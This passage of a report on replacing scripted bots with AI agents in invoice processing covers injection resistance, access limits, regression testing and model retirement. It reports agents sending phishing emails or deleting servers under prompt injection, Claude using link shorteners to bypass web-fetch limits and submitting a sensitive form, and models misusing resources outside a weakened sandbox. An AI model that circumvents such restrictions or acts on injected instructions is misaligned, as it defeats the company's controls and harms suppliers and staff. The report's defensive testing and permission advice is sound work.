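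Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. The cheaper Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly because of graphical computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). That matters to a company that wants a cheap model to process 10,000 invoices a month. Fable 5.1 also has a successor, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

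Nearly all these figures come from one developer's publications. VentureBeat compared what the large developers had published by spring 2026 and found a single score from OpenAI, for known attacks on connections to other services, and no injection results from Google. Security companies supply other evidence, but mostly without usable success rates. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes attacks that Zenity researchers demonstrated on five AI browsers and browser assistants at a conference in August. The researchers got Anthropic's browser extension to send phishing emails and Gemini in Chrome to delete cloud servers, although Gemini resisted the attacks best overall. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider in realistic office workflows. Demonstrations like Zenity's prove that an attack is possible but don't measure how likely it is.

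Every hostile invoice sent to the invoice company is an attempted attack. If 100 arrived in a year and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, there would be a 39% chance that at least one succeeded. Anthropic reasonably objects that real attackers seldom know the system they are attacking and risk detection each time they try. But an attacker may need only one forged invoice to succeed.

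### Restricting what the agent can reach

The company can keep the agent away from every site and application its work doesn't require. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic warns customers in its documentation that a model's behaviour is not a security control and tells them to limit network access to necessary destinations.

The restriction has to sit outside the model because agents sometimes look for ways around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool, and others in which it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. To catch shortened links, a filter should check both the address the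 agent requests and the page it finally leads to.

Exame also reports that newer models overstepped less often in a test where Anthropic deliberately weakened the isolation around its models. Mythos 5 misused resources outside its permitted area in 25.8% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 models.

Even a perfectly enforced list leaves a gap, because permission to connect to a destination is not limited to the operation the company intends. If the accounting system is on the list, the agent can reach both the posting form and the page with suppliers' bank details. UiPath's list covers applications and web addresses, so the company has to block the bank-details page by restricting the role of the agent's account. Klerk.ru recommends restricting permissions this way, so that an agent that reads outside mail cannot edit suppliers' records. An injected instruction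 might still lead the model to attempt a change, but the accounting system would reject it.

### Keeping instructions apart from content

A company can also try to stop outside text from reaching the part of the system that acts. One component without tools reads the invoice and returns only the supplier number, invoice number, order number, amount and bank account. Ordinary software checks that each value has the right format. A second component with tools receives these values but not the invoice. A request to change the supplier's record can't pass through a field that accepts only an amount.

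The format check protects better than searching invoices for suspicious phrases. As Financiarul's *Un fișier-capcană poate determina agenții AI să divulge datele firmei* points out, a document can present an improper request as a routine check or an urgent correction, and no list of phrases will include every version. But the format check can't detect a false value in the right format, such as a forger's bank account number, so the comparison at step 5 is still necessary.

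The separation suits standard invoices best. In a dispute about damaged goods, the supplier's own words are the evidence, and an agent that never sees them can't handle the case. The separation is also harder to maintain with a computer-use agent, because its screenshots show suppliers' comments alongside the buttons. A comment that the company kept out of the agent's input may reappear when the agent opens the order. The company would have to hide such fields from the agent's account or let a bot operate the screen.

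### Confirming sensitive changes through another channel

Before a supplier's new bank account takes effect, a clerk can phone the supplier to confirm it. The clerk has to use a number that was on record before the request arrived, because a forger would supply a false number along with the false account. The agent's user account must not be able to edit phone numbers either.

This check doesn't require anyone to recognise an injected instruction. It works equally well against a misreading by the agent or a forged letter that has fooled a clerk. If 40 suppliers a month changed banks and each call took ten minutes, the calls would take less than seven hours a month. The accounting system should keep the old account active until the clerk records the confirmation.

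This control protects only the fields somebody has listed. A phone call about a bank account does not stop an email that reveals one supplier's prices to another. The company can also list new recipients and attachments, but each addition takes staff time and slows the work.

### What an approval still achieves

An enforced list of approved applications limits the damage the agent can do. If the agent cannot reach the payroll system, text in an invoice cannot make it open a salary record. With a scripted bot, the company also knew what it was approving the bot to do in each application, because the script determined it. To regain some of that knowledge for the agent, the company has to record who can write text in each approved application and what the agent's account may do there.

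| Approved place | Who can write text there | What the agent's account should allow |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming invoices | Anyone who knows the address | Reading |
| Suppliers' records | Clerks | Reading |
| Orders and goods received | Buyers and warehouse staff, who may copy suppliers' words | Reading |
| Posting form | Clerks and the agent | Posting, within the limits on amounts |
| Email | Anyone | Reading, and drafts that a clerk sends |

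With these permissions, an injected instruction could still cause a wrong posting or a misleading draft, but it couldn't change a bank account or send a message unless the agent had another way to do so.

The company could test whether the approvals suffice by attacking a copy of its own process. Testers would put hostile text in every field that an outsider can fill, directly or through a clerk, and revise it after each failed attack. They would count changes in the accounting system and messages that left the company, because an agent can mention a suspicious request in its reasoning and still carry it out. Running the attacks with and without the model's safeguards would show how much the permissions protect on their own. The testers would also rename fields and add warnings to the approved screens, then count how often the agent stops for a person and how often it posts a wrong amount.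 If no forbidden change gets through even with the safeguards off, and the agent stops at the altered screens that matter, the approvals protect the company about as well as they did with the bot.

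## Whether a change to an agent can be tested before release

A test on a copy of the invoice process covers only one version of the agent. A new version will follow soon, because somebody will reword the prompt or the provider will withdraw the model. The company checked changes to the bot with a regression test, which reruns old test cases to see whether anything has broken. Because the bot is deterministic, running seven invoices once each was enough, and a single failure showed that something was wrong.

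An agent may pass or fail a single test by chance. *CASPER* (2026), which proposes a way to choose regression tests for systems built on language models, draws on earlier work arguing that one failed case doesn't show a regression and that testers should track groups of related cases instead. The company therefore runs the agent on a fixed collection of test cases, called an evaluation set, often several times per case, and estimates its success rate with a margin of error.

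### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent handles 100 test invoices without a failure. If its true failure rate were *f*, the chance of this would be (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰. At a rate of 3%, that chance is just under 5%, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. For larger tests with no failures, the 95% bound is approximately three divided by the number of invoices.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong invoices still possible among 10,000 |
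|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 3,480 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The seven invoices that are enough to test the bot show very little about the agent. UiPath's *Evaluations* recommends about 30 test cases for a simple agent and at least twice as many for a complex one. Thirty cases are enough to find a common fault, but an agent that passed them all could still get almost one invoice in ten wrong.

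Comparing two versions takes more runs. If success fell from 98% to 96%, the number of wrong invoices would double from 200 to 400 a month. The usual formula for the number of runs per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The formula gives about 1,140 runs per version. Running both versions on the same invoices can reduce that number. If 3% of the invoices succeeded only with the old version and 1% succeeded only with the new one, about 780 invoices would be enough.

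Differences are harder to detect when success rates are nearer 50%, because results then vary more. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that, with their 500 software problems, detecting a gain of two percentage points would take about nine runs of the whole set, or 4,500 attempts, and detecting a gain of one point would take about 36 runs.

All these figures depend on the runs being independent and the test invoices resembling the live ones. Running the same 100 invoices 30 times gives 3,000 runs, but little evidence about how the agent handles other invoices. A test set of only last year's ordinary invoices would also leave out this year's disputed ones.

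At $0.07 per invoice, the cost in the 2025 comparison of UiPath with a computer-use agent, 3,000 runs cost $210. Paying a clerk to establish the correct answers would cost more, because checking each invoice for six minutes would take 300 hours. The company can take the answers from its accounts instead, but they will include any mistakes in those accounts.

### Success on every run

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every run, it succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). A second agent might always handle nine kinds of invoice correctly and always fail on a tenth. It would succeed eight times in a row on 90% of the kinds, and the company could send the tenth kind to a clerk. Both agents have the same average success rate, so a tester can tell them apart only by running them repeatedly on the same cases.

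Several recent evaluations report such runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reruns benchmark tasks to check recorded scores. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests DeepSeek-V4-Pro on planning and optimisation problems, *AgentLens* (2026) tests GLM-5.1 on coding, and *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests data analysis in several stages.

| Evaluation | Runs per task | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time |
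|---|---|---|---|
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, 87 tasks | 5 | 28% | 14% |
| *ORAgentBench*, 107 tasks | 3 | 44% | 13% |
| *AgentLens*, 32 scenarios | 5 | 97% | 47% |
| *DMAIC-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash on 48 tasks | 3 | 54% | 31% |

Most of these tasks are much harder than posting an invoice, so the percentages don't apply to that kind of work. The gap between the last two columns matters more. In the first evaluation, single runs succeeded 19.3% of the time on average. If every task had the same chance of success, almost none would have passed five times in a row, yet 12 did. Failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which helps a company that can recognise those tasks in advance.

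In *AgentLens*, the overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, even though half the scenarios passed on some runs and failed on others. A company can therefore predict an agent's average monthly performance without knowing how it will handle a particular invoice.

Better models don't always behave more consistently. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Consistency also depends on the kind of task. In *DMAIC-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra was consistent on the tasks labelled "stop", solving each one either three times or not at all. On another group of tasks, 11 of the 13 agents didn't solve any task three times in a row.

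Even the amount of variation is hard to measure. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reran the same Claude Sonnet configuration in two separate sets. Results varied on 25% of the 87 tasks in one set and on 46% of the tasks in the other, which used 50 of the same 87.

### What can change the agent's behaviour

A company retests a bot when someone changes its script or an application it uses. An agent has more parts that can change, and the company controls only some of them.

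| What changes | Example in the invoice process | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A new sentence about credit notes | The company |
| Model | The provider retires the current version | The company until the retirement date, then the provider |
| Tools | The order search returns its results in another sequence | The company or its software supplier |
| Retrieved documents | A buyer edits the purchasing policy that the agent looks up | Staff, and suppliers for their own documents |
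| Mix of cases | More invoices arrive without an order number | Mostly the suppliers |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of tests that runs automatically after a change to the model, the prompt, the ranking of search results or the main documents. The tests check for breaches of fixed requirements, so harmless differences in wording don't cause failures. This works for recorded changes, but a change in the mix of cases the agent handles goes unrecorded and so wouldn't trigger the tests.

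A change in the mix of cases can lower an agent's success rate as much as a bad update can. Suppose the agent succeeds on 99% of ordinary invoices and 80% of those without an order number. If 5% of invoices lack the number, overall success is about 98%. If a new group of suppliers raises that share to 15%, success falls to about 96%, although the agent hasn't changed. Rerunning the frozen test set would not reveal the drop, because it still has the old mix. The company therefore has to track the success rate for each group of cases and how often each group occurs.

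### How long a model version lasts

Providers sell some models under dated names, so a company can avoid an unexpected switch by staying on one version until the provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while previews may get only two weeks. It may act faster for safety or legal reasons. GPT-5 and its dated version, gpt-5-2025-08-07, are both due to shut down on 11 December 2026, six months after the notice. Some customers may be able to keep a model longer by buying dedicated capacity.

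Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired. On 30 September 2026 the company announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it withdrew the model on 30 November. For each current model it also publishes a date before which it doesn't expect to retire it, usually a year after release. Amazon Bedrock and the version of Google Cloud that Google manages set their own dates, so customers there have to check separately.

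Anthropic has also removed the temperature setting, which companies used to limit variation. Starting with the API version dated 21 October 2026, any request that sets the temperature returns an error. In earlier versions, Claude 4.7 and later models accept only the default value. A release procedure that requires a low temperature can't be applied to these models.

A model's behaviour may also change while its name stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure as a possible cause. But ordinary variation between runs could explain a single failure just as well.

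Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how software projects on GitHub handle model retirements and estimates that 82% of changes away from a retired model came after the shutdown date. Longer notice seemed to help. For Anthropic's models, which were retired with 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of changes were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service retired with a year's notice. However, moving off that service required more rewriting, which may also have encouraged early planning.

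Kim's summary says the late changes came after the applications had started failing, but the evidence is weaker than that. Two people read a sample of the late changes and classed only 40% as repairs of live failures, while another 45% looked like planned work. Public projects also include experiments that nobody depends on, so a company's accounting department would probably do better. Still, only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite.

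Some applications hid the failure. One that was supposed to identify dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model was no longer available. If the invoice process treated a missing answer from the model as "no duplicate found", it could likewise post invoices without checking them for duplicates.

### What an update changes

Newer models usually score better on average, but an average can rise while particular cases get worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 900 questions and instructions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a case as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the success rate at following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but performance got reliably worse on 8.3% of the instructions and reliably better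 on 11.3%.

The next update lowered the same score by 3.9 points under strict marking and by 0.04 points when the marker ignored small differences in format. Software that expects a supplier number in a fixed format could reject an answer because of such a difference, even though a person might not notice it.

Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* covers work closer to the invoice process. Toloka, which sells evaluations of AI systems, ran agents five times on each of 711 business tasks and compared the final state of the database with the correct one. At the medium effort setting, GPT-5.5 succeeded 65.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 62.0% and GPT-5.6 Terra 57.0%, although Sol had scored higher than GPT-5.5 in seven of eight public agent evaluations.

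Toloka then read the records of every task whose result had changed sharply. In two-thirds of the tasks that got worse, the new model had written a wrong value or done something extra, such as opening a second ticket for the same case. The invoice agent would make a similar error if it posted an invoice correctly and then posted it again.

Toloka collected the GPT-5.5 runs in April and May and the GPT-5.6 runs in July, so an unseen change in OpenAI's service could explain part of the difference. It also ran too few tests across the six business areas to show that Sol's drop in score would recur in other kinds of business. The other 11 upgrades that Toloka compared within a model family all improved the score. A company should therefore expect most updates to help, but test each one because it can't tell in advance which won't.

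Nobody has a dependable way to predict which cases an update will break, so testers can't safely save work by running only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tried measures such as the new model's confidence and found that none worked across all the updates and tasks. Each case also needs more than one run. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared versions of small open models and found that single runs missed 42% of the cases that had reliably changed. It recommends at least three runs.

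*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested updates of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that large regressions were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt left out as for those it stated. If the invoice agent has always copied the buyer into emails without being told to, it may stop after a model update. The company can reduce this risk by writing the habits it relies on into the prompt and adding a test for each.

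### Evaluation tools from the vendors

UiPath lets developers build evaluation sets from test runs, from scratch, or from records of live runs that users have rated. Each case pairs an input with the expected output or behaviour. In a preview feature, a language model can generate inputs and simulate the agent's tools, so the test doesn't post real invoices. Developers can run the same set with several models and compare the scores. UiPath's *uip agent eval* describes commands that store the sets as files, which a company can version together with the prompt.

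ServiceNow's *General guidelines for AI agent and agentic workflow evaluation* starts from logs of past runs. Users filter the logs by date to make sure they measure the latest version of a workflow, and can produce new runs if there are too few logs. Microsoft's *Set up human evaluation for your agents (preview)* describes a preview feature in which colleagues answer a questionnaire about each of an agent's responses. Microsoft advises against using the feature for live work.

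These tools make repeated testing easier, but a company can use them to fit the prompt too closely to the test cases. UiPath's Optimize feature, for example, reads the evaluation results, runs up to ten passes and suggests changes to the prompt that should raise the score. After a company has tuned the prompt to 30 invoices, success on those 30 is weak evidence that the agent will handle others correctly. The company needs a second set of invoices that neither the developers nor Optimize has used.

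Demonstrations are a poor substitute for such a set. In Ali and colleagues' study, the bank's panel scored ten platforms on nine capabilities after watching vendors' demonstrations, and the nine scores rose and fell together almost perfectly. The researchers concluded that the panel had partly scored the presentation, and they now recommend measuring reliability over repeated runs.

### How graders make mistakes

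A person or a program has to decide whether each test run succeeded. UiPath's deterministic graders apply fixed rules, such as checking whether an output exactly matches the expected one or has a similar structure. Its other graders use a language model, either to judge whether an output means the same as the expected one or to assess the whole run. UiPath recommends a model-based grader by default for grading a whole output, and exact matching for numbers and other strictly defined values.

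For a posting, the company should check that the supplier, amount, order and bank account exactly match the correct ones. A language model told to allow for reasonable variation might give a high score to a posting that is correct except for its order number. Language models are more useful for judging emails, which can be correct in many wordings.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. The grader was wrong in 10.7% of them, and the task itself was broken in another 4.7%. The audit didn't cover runs marked as successes, so it doesn't measure how often graders accept bad work, which is the more dangerous mistake before a release. Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

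*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that faults in the stages of an evaluation compound. If three stages were each valid 95% of the time and their faults were independent, the result would be valid at most 86% of the time. Models from one provider may share a bias, which would make even this figure too optimistic.

A weak grader also makes changes harder to detect. If it passed 99% of correct runs but also 30% of wrong ones, a true fall in accuracy from 98% to 96% would appear as a fall from 97.6% to 96.2%, and detecting it would take about 2,450 runs per version instead of 1,140. Clean results would also be weaker evidence. Even if the grader passed every correct run, but still passed 30% of wrong ones, up to 14 invoices in 10,000 could be wrong after 3,000 runs without a reported failure, instead of ten.

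The grader's model can also change. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that grade search results. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash produced a regression rate of only 2.3% with one grading prompt, but a second prompt led to much higher rates for nearly all model families. UiPath's *Evaluate the agent* recommends GPT-4.1 as a grader, and OpenAI plans to shut that model down on 14 January 2027. A company that replaced the agent's model and the grader's model together couldn't tell which change had affected the score. The company should first test the new grader on old runs whose correct grades are known.

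Checking the final accounts avoids most of these problems. But an agent could change a supplier's bank account and then change it back, and the final record would look correct even if a payment had gone out in between. Toloka found that GPT-5.6 more often tried to reverse values it had just written.

A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show how a run failed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that scorers count refusals as failures. An invoice that the agent hands to a clerk and one that it pays to a forger would likewise both count as failures. The company should count these outcomes separately and set its strictest limit on payments to forgers.

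### Releasing a new version in stages

A release process for the invoice agent could keep the order of the bot's process and add steps after the test:

1. Record the model version, prompt, tools, rules and grader as one release.
2. Test the rules around the tools like any other software.
3. Run the old and new versions several times on the same evaluation set.
4. Run the new version beside the old one on live invoices, without letting it post or send anything.
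5. Give the new version 5% of the invoices, and increase its share if it does well.
6. Monitor the results and return to the old version if errors exceed a limit set in advance.

The second step keeps the most from bot governance. A rule that refuses an invoice number already posted for the same supplier behaves the same whichever model makes the call, so one test per case is still enough. If Toloka's finding about extra actions held for the invoice agent, this rule would stop the second posting even if nobody had predicted the change. The company has less to learn from the evaluation set when more of its safety depends on such rules.

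OpenAI also advises customers to run representative requests on both models before switching. Running both versions side by side on live invoices goes further, because it uses the current mix of cases and can cover all 10,000 in a month. If the two versions disagreed on 4% of the invoices, a clerk who spent six minutes on each disagreement would need 40 hours to review them. The clerk wouldn't see the invoices that both versions got wrong in the same way, so the company should also check a random sample of the rest. The comparison is weakest for long cases, because a version that isn't allowed to email the buyer never receives a reply, and nobody learns what it would have done next.

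Gradual rollout covers that gap but takes time. With 5% of the invoices, the new version would handle about 1,000 in 60 days, Anthropic's minimum notice period. Detecting a fall from 98% to 96% requires 1,140. The company could start at 20% and pass 1,140 in under three weeks, but this would expose four times as many invoices to an untried version. It could avoid this choice by testing a likely successor before the provider announces a retirement.

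Monitoring depends on somebody finding the errors. Suppliers will complain if they are paid too little, but may not if they are paid twice. The company therefore needs to audit a random sample of completed invoices, including those that raised no alarm.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to live work, with stricter requirements for agents that act without a person's approval. But 75% of teams in the case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) had no set of test cases with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons of versions, which reflect real work but find a fault only after it has affected somebody.

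### What rollback cannot undo

Returning to the old version changes what the agent does next but doesn't undo its past actions. A sent email can't be taken back, and a payment may be impossible to recover if it went to a forger rather than an honest supplier. Deleted records can be recovered only from a backup the agent can't access.

Gradual rollout limits the number of such actions. If the new version got 4% of invoices wrong and nobody noticed for a week, a full release would produce about 93 wrong invoices and a 5% release about five. The company would still need approval before payments and emails to new recipients, where even one mistake may be too many.

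Rollback also requires the old version to be available. Requests to the old model fail after its retirement date, so a company that switches 45 days into a 60-day notice period has 15 days to go back. After that, it has to fall back on another tested model, the bot for standard invoices, or clerks. Old prompts don't have this problem because the company owns them.

### Whether test scores predict live failures

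Testing a change before release depends on the evaluation set resembling live work. *AlphaEval* (2026), which built its tasks from the requirements of companies that use agents, gives three reasons why benchmarks often don't. Real tasks have requirements that nobody has written down, experts judge results by several standards at once, and those standards keep changing. Invoice processing has clearer answers than most office work, so the problem is probably smaller there, except in disputes.

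Agreement between tests doesn't prove that they predict live results. Toloka's scores for 17 other models correlated at 0.90 with their public results, but the two sets of results differed on whether GPT-5.6 was an improvement. A test can rank a wide range of models well and still give the wrong result for the one update a company is considering.

A company could check its evaluation set by writing down, before each release, the failure rate it expects for each group of invoices. After the release, auditors who don't know the prediction would examine a random sample of live invoices. If they found 20 errors in 1,000, the true rate would probably lie between 1.2% and 3.1%, which is precise enough to show that a prediction of 0.5% was too low. Serious errors, such as payments to a wrong account, would need their own count and a much larger sample.

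One accurate prediction could be chance, so the company would have to repeat this over many releases, including some that it expected to perform worse and limited to a small share of invoices. If the live rates stayed close to the predictions, and lower-scoring versions also made more mistakes in live work, the company could use the evaluation set to decide on releases. If the predictions failed mainly for one group, such as disputes, it could keep people in charge of that group and rely on the test for the other invoices.
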